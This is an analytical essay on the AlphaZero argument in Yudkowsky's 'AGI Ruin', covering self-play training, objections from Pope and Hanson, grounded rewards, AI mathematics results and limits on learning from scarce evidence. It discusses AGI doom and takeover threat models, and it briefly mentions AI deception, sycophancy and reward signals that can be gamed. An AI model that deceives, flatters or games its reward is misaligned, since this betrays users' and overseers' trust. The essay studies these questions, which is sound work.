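# The AlphaZero analogy in "AGI Ruin" and real-world domains where data are scarce

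## What the argument claims and how AlphaZero learned

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022. Its 43 numbered points support the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, would by default kill everyone. The first point concerns how far and how fast such a system could surpass its makers. Yudkowsky's only evidence for this point is AlphaZero, a program for board games that DeepMind introduced in December 2017.

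AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) through self-play. It produced its own practice data by playing against itself, and it never saw a human game. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, had done the same for Go alone. Yudkowsky draws a good deal from this in a single paragraph, which contains at least five claims:

1. AlphaZero passed everything humans had learned about Go, without human games or instruction, "after a day or so of self-play".
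2. The lack of human teachers therefore sets no human ceiling, a point at which an AI stops improving because people have nothing more to teach it.
3. AGI will not be bound by the speed at which humans learn.
4. A mind much smarter than a human needs less evidence to arrive at an idea, and the theoretical limits on learning from evidence are very high.
5. Events need not, by default, unfold slowly enough for people to react.

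AlphaZero supports some of these claims much better than others. It did surpass human Go knowledge, and its training time is some evidence about learning speed. It doesn't support the claim about evidence, since the program needed millions of games. Yudkowsky supports that claim separately, by remarking on how many hypotheses one bit of information can rule out. The claim about reaction time depends on laboratories, factories and governments as well as on learning, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects more gradual change, disputes it.

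### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's method, which combines a neural network with a search procedure. AlphaZero kept this method with small changes.

The network takes a board position $s$ and outputs a probability for every possible move, written $p$, and a number $v$ that estimates the result of the game. Its weights start out random, so its outputs are useless at first.

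Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, taking about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation walks down a tree of positions, and at every position it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of $Q + U$. Here $Q$ is the average value the search has so far found beneath that move, and $U$ is a bonus for exploration:

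$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N$ is the number of visits, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The bonus shrinks as visits to a move increase, so the search begins with moves the network favours and shifts towards moves that have done well in the simulations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program averages that value into every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program uses the visit counts to calculate new move probabilities, $\pi$, which are usually much better than the network's own.

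The program then picks a move according to $\pi$ and carries on, playing both sides, until the game ends. It scores the final board by the rules and records the outcome $z$: +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with 0 for a draw in AlphaZero's version. Finally, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from what the search found, and the third keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting. The adjusted network guides the next games, and the cycle repeats.

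The network thus learns to predict, without searching, what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from that better prediction. Without the outcome $z$, the network and the search could converge on moves that lose. After 40 days of training, the search still made the program much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program rated 5,185. On the Elo scale, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about 75% of the time.

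### Was it "a day or so"?

The usual benchmark is AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Versions of AlphaGo before AlphaGo Zero were first trained on thousands of human amateur and professional games (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero did so after 30 hours.

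| Run | Training time | Self-play games | Overtook its yardstick after | Match result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 36 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | – | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 140 million | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | won 61% against the smaller AlphaGo Zero |
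| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 2 hours (Elmo) | won 91.2% against Elmo |

Shorter training times for Go also circulate, but the journal version is the one to use. The preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), gave 8 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, and 34 hours and 21 million games for the whole run. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, pointed out the change on a computer-Go mailing list and wondered whether it was a typo.

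Yudkowsky's phrase is accurate if surpassing the program that beat Lee Sedol counts as surpassing human knowledge. That program, AlphaGo Lee, lost one game of the match, so a stricter reader might require the 100–0 result at 72 hours, but the difference matters little.

The phrase leaves out how much practice AlphaZero got in those hours. Its games came from 5,000 of Google's specialised chips running at once. McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, calculates that AlphaGo Zero's three days held about eight years of thinking time, through roughly thousandfold parallelism. (At 200 moves a game, it would be nearer twelve years.) By hour 30, AlphaZero had completed about a tenth of its training steps, which suggests some 15 million games. A professional who played ten games a day for forty years would play fewer than 150,000. The claim about AlphaZero's learning speed is therefore supported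 only if speed is measured in elapsed time, because it learned slowly per game.

The claim that it managed without human games is better supported, because DeepMind ran the comparison. Silver's team trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used much the same algorithm but started from human games. It also relied on handcrafted features, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human data.

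AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players before it had learned some of what they teach beginners. It found several standard corner sequences by itself and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. But it was surprisingly late to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons.

### What Go supplied

AlphaGo Zero was given some knowledge of Go, although the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues describes it as learning "without human knowledge". The paper's list of what the program received begins with perfect knowledge of the rules, including the legal moves in every position. The programmers also matched the network's structure to the grid of the board and used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero dropped the use of symmetry and kept the rest.

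The rules of Go also serve as a perfect simulator, a program that computes the result of each action, so a system can practice without acting in the real world. This matters because the search uses the rules at every step. At 1,600 simulations a move, McAllester's estimate of thinking time implies about a trillion simulated continuations in three days, and the rules gave the correct board position after every move in them.

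AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games per iteration, each from an empty board, and a lost game used up only computer time. Within a game, the search could also return to the same position and try another move, whereas a chemist can't restore a used sample to try another experiment.

The score was exact as well. The objective function, the rule that scores an outcome, was a win or a loss. Even for Go this took a little engineering, because human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, and that is a judgement. The robotics researcher Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo while on sabbatical, explains the fix in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode of May 2026. Computer Go uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a program can count the final board without any judgement, at the price of sometimes crediting a player with points that a human would write off. (Jang also reckons that a few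 thousand dollars of rented computing now buys what once took DeepMind a research team and millions.)

Lastly, self-play supplied an equally strong opponent at every stage. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little from the results. AlphaGo Zero played against its best version so far, which was replaced only when a new version won more than 55% of the games in a 400-game trial. AlphaZero used its latest network on both sides.

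Silver's team wrote that the approach is "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. A textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, but only the algorithm was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that beat Stockfish could not play Go.

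### A counterexample and a model

One can use AlphaZero in two ways, and much of the dispute over Yudkowsky's item comes from running them together.

The first use of the analogy is as a counterexample to the claim that an AI must stall once humans can no longer teach it. AlphaZero had no human teachers at any point and still surpassed the best human players. Even if Go is special, a single exception is enough to disprove a claim about all cases. Yudkowsky uses the analogy this way when he writes that anyone counting on a stall at human level in Go "would have relied on vacuum".

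The argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. A sceptic can still hold the narrower view that AI will stall wherever nothing replaces the teacher. In Go, the rules and the score replaced the teacher. It is not obvious what would do so in a data-limited domain, where useful observations are slow, costly or few and nobody can simulate them well. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to the analogy on roughly these grounds.

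Using AlphaZero to predict how AI will master fields such as drug development or materials science requires a further premise. Either the new field has its own equivalent of AlphaZero's simulator and score, or an AI can build adequate ones from limited data, or skill acquired where practice is easy carries over to fields where it is difficult. AlphaZero is not evidence for any of these. Yudkowsky does not claim that AlphaZero's training method transfers directly. Item 11 of "AGI Ruin" points out that nobody could carry out a million failed training runs at building nanotechnology, and that an AI able to do such work would have to generalise far beyond its training. His prediction about AGI therefore rests on generalisation, and the Go example shows only that one common reason for expecting AI to stall is bad.

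Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps the two uses separate. It assumes that there is no human ceiling on AI capability, and it cites superhuman chess, Go and shogi as a "proof of concept" for clearly defined tasks. To support the wider conclusion, it adds that AI systems are becoming more general and that a search for a principled reason why progress should stop at human level found none. It calls this last point "somewhat anecdotal", which is fair, because the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

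MIRI restated the argument in *The Problem* (2025). Its first section, "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities", cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing to playing far above any human in three days. The section now relies mostly on other points: the switching speed of transistors, the size of computer memory, the ease of adding processors and the prospect of AI that improves itself. It does not claim that smarter minds need less evidence. Omitting that claim makes the argument easier to defend but less helpful for fields where evidence is scarce.

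*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the views of eight team members on Yudkowsky's list. The first item was among those they agreed with most. One member agreed but rejected the implication that progress would be discontinuous. Another agreed strongly but suspected that the wider machine-learning community would not. However, some members rated a short summary instead of the original. The summary covered human ability, learning speed and evidence but omitted the sentence about having time to react.

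Yudkowsky had considered the objection that Go is a special case well before "AGI Ruin". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a MIRI post from October 2017, he used the program as evidence that AI abilities can grow very fast, against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower progress spread across many firms. He granted that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play" but answered that humans had the same closed system and still needed centuries. That is a good reply about speed of thought, but it does not cover fields where the learner has to wait for real-world results. Yudkowsky saw this gap and suggested that Hanson's side might now argue that the environment holds many empirical facts that are hard to learn however fast one thinks. He doubted this, and proposed writing the assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

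## Can AI surpass humans where nothing scores its attempts?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who puts the chance of doom from AI at around 5%, set out the main objection in March 2023. He was responding to Yudkowsky's remarks on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, not to "AGI Ruin". On the podcast, Yudkowsky used Go to argue that AI abilities can jump. He said that programs became competitive with professionals, one beat a world champion a year later, and a year after that DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games.

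Pope's answer takes up four paragraphs of a long post. The part that bears on the human ceiling has five steps:

1. Go has a simple, known objective function.
2. A computer can therefore simulate any number of games and score the program's play exactly in each.
3. This is why DeepMind could leave out human knowledge.
4. Open-ended work such as scientific research has uncertain objectives. Nobody can press a button, generate a million scientific advances and score how useful each one is.
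5. In such work, substitutes for human demonstrations are therefore much harder to find.

The argument's steps about Go are correct. Its step about research is true of research as a whole, although a machine can score many parts of it. Pope concludes only that human data are hard to replace, which leaves open whether a system that starts from human data can go on to surpass people. AlphaGo Master did so in Go, but it also learned from Go's exact score, so the hard case is a field with plenty of human examples and no score.

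Pope also argues that a sudden leap in one narrow task is a poor guide to general intelligence. He writes that DeepMind could probably take about a second to train a network that sorts lists better than any human, using a general architecture and no lists sorted by people. Nobody would take that as a sign that AI was about to overtake humans in general. Performance on a single task often leaps during training, while competence across many tasks grows more smoothly.

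That is a good answer to the podcast argument, but it weakens the first item of "AGI Ruin" less, because nobody thought human skill at sorting lists was hard to beat. People had spent centuries accumulating knowledge of Go, so it was informative that a program needed none of it.

### What Yudkowsky replied

Yudkowsky first commented that Pope's post was "kinda long" and asked him to name its strongest part. He wondered why anyone would respond to an unscripted podcast for a lay audience when more detailed arguments existed, and suggested picking an item from "AGI Ruin" instead. Pope had already written a post about item 16, which concerns the goals that training produces, but not about the first item.

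Pope chose his section on whether current AI systems improve themselves as the strongest part of his post. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had misunderstood his claim, which was only that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope added the correction to his post but held that Yudkowsky's argument still failed, because developers can build systems that learn continuously and choose not to. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned only between games, but DeepMind could have had it learn after every move.

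None of Yudkowsky's comments under the post addresses the passage about Go, and he does not appear to have answered it since. Item 11 of "AGI Ruin" comes closest to an answer. There he expects a powerful AI to generalise far beyond its training. If so, an AI could become capable on tasks where its attempts are scored, then apply that capability to tasks where they aren't. Pope's objection does not rule this out, and recent results on research judgement, discussed below, give some evidence about it.

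### Hanson's version of 2017

The economist Robin Hanson had already made a broader objection in October 2017, in his reply to Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero on MIRI's site. Yudkowsky had argued that Hanson's view gave too much weight to accumulated knowledge and to specialised components from many companies, since AlphaGo Zero needed neither. It was simpler than its predecessors, and in about two years a single laboratory had gone from programs that no professional feared to programs that none could beat. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen this and had lost money betting against it.

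Hanson replied that the dispute was instead about how fast one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He said computer science already had simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat humans at particular tasks, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience of software, most real problems need complicated combinations of tools. He thought the best evidence on whether broad ability requires complexity would come from systems that have broad ability, such as the human brain.

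Several readers protested that Hanson was treating a surprising result as no evidence at all. He compared it to a large terrorist attack. One attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each quiet day is slight evidence that they are not, and over a long enough period the two may cancel out. The comparison is fair if quiet days are as informative as Hanson assumed, but in AI, periods without surprising results soon became rare.

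On the need for complicated combinations of tools, the years since have gone against Hanson. Engineers designed the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, for text. As Pope himself points out, it also learns to recognise images, play games and process audio with almost no modification. One simple design has turned out to cover a great deal. But language models got their breadth by training on an enormous amount of human writing, which is the ingredient that AlphaGo Zero did without. So the same development that counts against Hanson's picture of software also leaves Pope's objection standing. (One of Hanson's readers had anticipated Pope in 2017, remarking that Go is easy to simulate, whereas physicists struggle to simulate even atoms well.)

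### Letting the world keep score

Pope's premise about research would be much weaker if the scores could come from the world itself. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that they can. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error.

They agree with much of Pope's diagnosis. Programs like AlphaZero, they write, "did not leap the gap" between simulations with precisely defined rewards and a reality in which problems are open-ended and rewards seem ill-defined. They also accept a limited human ceiling. If human experts judge an AI's proposals before anyone has tried them, the AI cannot discover strategies that the experts undervalue.

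Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the consequences of an action. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake and reported whether it was tasty, rather than from an expert who approved of the recipe after reading it. Silver and Sutton list dozens of other possible signals, including costs, error rates, exam results, crop yields, profits and energy consumption.

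No single measurement would be enough to train a useful general assistant, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes combining several. A neural network takes in the AI's interactions with its user and its surroundings, and outputs one number as the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The AI learns by trial and error to raise that number, while the user's reports of satisfaction adjust how the network calculates it. This way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

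They also want the AI to learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. The AI could then test plans without carrying them out, as the rules allow in Go. Unlike the rules of Go, the model would contain mistakes, and the AI would have to keep correcting it from experience.

The proposal does more to answer the complaint that research has no score than the complaint about the quantity of data. In one example, an AI tries to reduce global warming and takes measured carbon dioxide levels as its reward. Those levels are objective, but they change slowly and depend on what billions of other people do, so an AI could hardly tell from them which of its actions had helped. In another, an AI looks for stronger materials using measurements from a materials simulator, which assumes that somebody has already built a good simulator. A third uses exam results to reward an AI for helping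 someone learn a language. Exam results arrive sooner and are easy to attribute, but a student can improve them without learning much of the language.

Go's score had none of these defects, because it came at the end of every game, depended only on the two players' moves, and was exactly what DeepMind wanted to maximise. Silver and Sutton hope that user feedback will catch badly chosen rewards, but they offer "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also concede that physical experience, such as the results of a drug trial, takes time to collect.

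Both men have since founded companies on these ideas. Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. It was valued at $5 billion in 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton left Keen, programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). A human brain uses roughly the same amount of power.

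Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, is based on what he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call the "big world hypothesis", which is in tension with the AlphaZero analogy. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an AI must constantly update its approximations. They also consider synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, an AI has to do much of its practising in the world, where it cannot play millions of games in a day. The approach has serious investors, but their backing is not evidence that grounded rewards work in open-ended research.

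### Mathematics

Mathematics is the research field most like Go, because once a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check every step without human judgment. An AI can therefore make as many attempts as its computing power allows.

According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Human proofs made up about a thousandth of the total, but they may have mattered more than that suggests, because a program that cannot yet prove anything scores zero on every attempt at a hard theorem and can't learn which attempts came closest. Go doesn't have this problem, since even a game between two players who move at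 random produces a winner.

In 2026, AI results in mathematics went far beyond school contests. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

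AI's results do not appear to come mainly from brute-force searches for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

These results are better evidence against a human ceiling than AlphaZero's games are. The problems were open, so the models had no human solution to copy, and many of the best mathematicians alive had tried to solve them. The models also solved them after training on human text, so starting from human data evidently does not limit an AI to the level of the people who wrote the data.

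The models of 2026 began with much of what mathematicians have written down, whereas AlphaZero began with the rules of a game and random weights, so these results are not evidence that AI can learn mathematics without people. They also don't refute Pope, whose objection concerned fields that lack a reliable score. Mathematicians also do work that no proof checker can assess, such as deciding which questions deserve attention or which definitions will be useful. The ranking in djbinder's count depends on what people chose to write papers about, so it too reflects human interest.

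### Alignment research

Research on making AI systems safe gives a closer test, since some of it has a score and some of it does not.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each kind was measurable, so an agent could try a remedy, check whether the misbehaviour had decreased, and try again. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

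In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a skill with no such feedback by asking models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Newer models did not improve on this. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found two models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

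With only 92 pairs, small differences in score could easily be due to chance. A model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November scores don't necessarily mean that models have got worse. The gap between the models and the human estimate is harder to explain by chance.

By November 2026 the leading models had become extremely good at mathematics and programming, but this had not given them good judgement about research proposals. The contrast fits Pope's objection well, and it counts somewhat against the idea that ability acquired on scored tasks will carry over by itself to tasks without scores.

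There are two reasons for caution. The agents in the first study succeeded partly because people had identified the failures and worked out how to measure them, so human input had moved from demonstrating solutions to designing the score. The second test could not have detected superhuman judgement, because it counts every disagreement with the experts as an error, even when the model's judgement is better. This builds the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe into the test. To get past it, someone would have to carry out the proposals and see which ones worked, which could take months for each pair.

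### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy shows that even a perfect simulator and an exact score may not be enough. Seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe. They write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. A power usually can't get far alone, so players have to support each other's moves and judge whom to trust. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

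In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. It became superhuman in a two-player variant of Diplomacy. In the full game, it learned a style of play that fitted badly with the play of programs trained on human games, and the researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman results.

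The difference comes from the number of players. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem says that

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two players' strategies, which may include random choices, and $u$ is the first player's expected score. A player who finds the best $x$ scores at least $v$ on average against any opponent. A Go program can therefore ignore how people play. If it finds such a strategy by playing against itself, human opponents cannot exploit it.

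This guarantee does not hold for seven players. The game can have many equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player gains by changing strategy alone. A strategy from one equilibrium may do badly among players who have settled on another, just as driving on the left works in Britain but not in France. A program that practises only with copies of itself may learn a consistent set of conventions that no human shares.

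The researchers' solution was to bring human data back. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human players. They then used self-play in which each player $i$ tries to maximise, in simplified form,

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\Vert\, \tau_i)$$

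The first term is the player's expected score when everyone follows the strategies $\pi$. The second is a penalty that grows as the player's own strategy $\pi_i$ departs from $\tau_i$, the imitation of human play. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, with high values producing humanlike play and low values letting the program pursue points more freely.

Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they came first and third in an Elo ranking. They did so even though Diplodocus needed human games to learn what other players were likely to do.

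## How much can be learned from little evidence?

Diplodocus and AlphaZero could play as many practice games as their developers would pay for. Most scientists have no such supply of data, and Yudkowsky's claims about learning speed and evidence matter most in their fields.

Yudkowsky bases his claim about evidence on his remark about information, not on AlphaZero. He writes that each bit a mind could not fully predict can eliminate at most half of the probability the mind has spread over its hypotheses. Twenty halvings are enough to single out one hypothesis from a million.

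### The limit on a single observation

Suppose a learner has a list of hypotheses with a probability for each, and every hypothesis fixes in advance what the next observation will be. The learner's probability for an outcome, $p$, is then the total probability of the hypotheses that predict it. If the outcome occurs, all the other hypotheses drop out, and the survivors are ones that held a fraction $p$ of the probability beforehand. (If the list also includes hypotheses that merely make the outcome likely, those that fix it held less than $p$.)

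An outcome with a probability of one half therefore removes half of the probability, but an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand removes 99.9% of it. So the wording of "AGI Ruin", which MIRI hosts on its site, is wrong about surprises if "bit" means any yes-or-no observation. It is right on average. A "yes" occurs with probability $p$ and removes $1-p$, while a "no" occurs with probability $1-p$ and removes $p$, so the expected share removed is

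$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Yudkowsky (2008) stated this correctly in *That Alien Message*, writing that one more bit "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half". The later slip doesn't weaken his argument, which requires the claim to hold only on average.

Now take a learner with $2^{20}$ equally likely hypotheses, or about a million. Finding the true one takes 20 bits. Twenty yes-or-no observations can supply them if every answer is reliable and splits the remaining hypotheses evenly. But suppose the instrument gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. With an error rate of $q$, each reading carries at most

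$$C(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. For $q = 0.4$ this comes to 0.029, so the learner needs about 690 readings. No amount of cleverness brings that number down, but a better instrument does. With an error rate of 10%, the same job takes about 38.

Extra readings are no help at all when two theories predict the same thing. Bayes' rule gives the odds between theories $A$ and $B$ after a reading $x$:

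$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both theories give $x$ the same probability, the middle ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This happened in physics around 1900. Albert Michelson had looked for signs of the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects shorten as they move through it, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity predicted the same null result without an ether, so repeating Michelson's experiment, even a thousand times, could not have decided between the two theories.

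Yudkowsky's claim could still hold in many cases. Human scientists overlook evidence they already have, and often nobody has thought of the right hypothesis. A smarter mind could make better use of that evidence and think of hypotheses that humans have missed. But where the existing data are noisy or don't distinguish between competing theories, it would need more or different data, just as humans would.

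### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* is a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, and over six weeks the changes encode a grid of about 4.2 million bits. Humanity then has ten years to think before the next grid arrives. The grids are frames of a video from a universe with different physics, and the third frame gives physicists enough evidence to correct their theory of how things move there. The senders are slow and not very bright, and humanity eventually outwits them.

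Yudkowsky's moral is that Einstein did not come close to using sensory data efficiently. He also claims that, in the real world, a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. The story illustrates this claim but is not evidence for it, because Yudkowsky chose both the message and what people decoded from it.

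The LessWrong wiki's summary, which *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* reproduces, makes a weaker claim. In it, people deduce only "principles on the order of Galilean gravity", such as the constant acceleration of falling objects, from one or two frames. Even for this, one or two frames are too few if they give only the apple's position. Two frames give a speed, three give an acceleration, and a fourth is needed to check that the acceleration is constant.

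The computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long rebuttal in April 2023. Titotal accepts that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. For instance, if an apple turns slightly between two frames, it can be recognized as a solid three-dimensional object. But the returns diminish fast, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Watching an object fall also doesn't reveal why it falls. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, yet in a video of two falling apples, both accelerate downwards and neither visibly approaches the other.

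The attraction between them is real but tiny. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, each accelerates towards the other at

$$a = \frac{Gm}{r^2} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11} \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-11}\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The post gives $2\times10^{-12}$, which is less than a tenth of this, apparently because titotal forgot to divide the force by the mass. Two other figures are wrong as a result. Alone in a vacuum, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not five days, and in ten seconds each would move about 13 ångströms, not one.

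Even with this correction, the webcam would not show the apples' attraction to each other. In a high-definition picture of a scene a metre wide, each pixel covers about half a millimetre, several hundred thousand times the distance the apples move in those ten seconds. A gentle breeze also pushes them billions of times harder than gravity pulls them together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two masses in the 1790s, he needed a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

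Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. The early evidence was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century (the post has 38, an older estimate) and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the sun. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The post's pictures of an apple and some grass also turn out to be computer graphics, made with code that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

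### Simple theories and short programs

A defender of Yudkowsky's claim can answer that a superintelligence would not start with every theory on an equal footing. *That Alien Message* takes its standard from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. Each hypothesis $h$ starts with a probability of roughly

$$P(h) \propto 2^{-\ell(h)}$$

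where $\ell(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its predictions. Every extra bit of program halves the starting probability, and one bit of evidence makes up for it. The basic laws of physics are short in the right mathematical notation. If they take up some thousands of bits, a webcam frame with millions of bits looks like more than enough evidence.

titotal's objection mostly survives this, because the program has to produce the frames as well as the laws. A program that contains general relativity needs a planet somewhere out of view, about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as the apple. A program in which things simply accelerate downwards can produce the same frames with less. If both programs predict the same frames, further frames leave the shorter one ahead.

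The defender might then say that the shortest program for a world with apples, grass and cameras starts from the true laws and derives everything else from them, adding only the camera's location in that universe. This could be right, but nobody has calculated the programs' lengths, which also depend on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which is trivial for a large dataset but could be decisive with three frames. And no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so a real superintelligence would have to approximate it.

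There is a weaker reading, closer to what Yudkowsky wrote. He says that relativity would be under consideration but "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". This is much easier to believe. Mathematicians had described curved spaces before Einstein had any use for them, and a mind that worked through all the simple theories would come across relativity whether or not it ever saw an apple. But then the apple does hardly any of the work, and the example shows little about learning from evidence. (A monkey at a typewriter, titotal remarks, could also write down Newton's equations.)

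Still, having the right theory as a candidate early is valuable because it helps a scientist know what to measure. Einstein calculated how far the sun should bend starlight before anyone had observed it, and astronomers could then test the theory by photographing an eclipse. A mind that thinks of the right theory sooner can need much less evidence, although it still needs observations to test the theory.

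### Two hours of Atari

Whether machines can learn as much per observation as people do is also an empirical question. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a descendant of AlphaZero that learned 26 Atari video games from about two hours of play each. The human tester used as the benchmark had practised for about as long. EfficientZero's mean score was 194% of the tester's, and its median score was 109%. DeepMind's earlier program DQN had needed about 500 times as much play for similar results.

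Unlike AlphaZero, EfficientZero did not receive the rules, so it had to learn a model of what each action leads to and search for good moves inside that model. Training also compared the model's prediction of the next state with the network's encoding of the actual next screen, so the program could learn from every frame, including the many in which the score did not change.

Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero against Christiano in their dispute over whether AI improves gradually. It is good evidence that better algorithms can greatly reduce the data needed, and that a program can match a person given the same hours of practice on a narrow task. It is weaker evidence that machines can learn from much less data than people need. A few games in which the program scored many times the human result raise its mean score, and in the median game it was barely ahead. A successor, EfficientZero V2, reached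 a median of 129% in 2024, a modest gain for three years.

Large language models are far behind people by this measure, since they train on trillions of words, more than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. For science, though, it matters more how much a trained model can work out about something new.

### Physics from old texts

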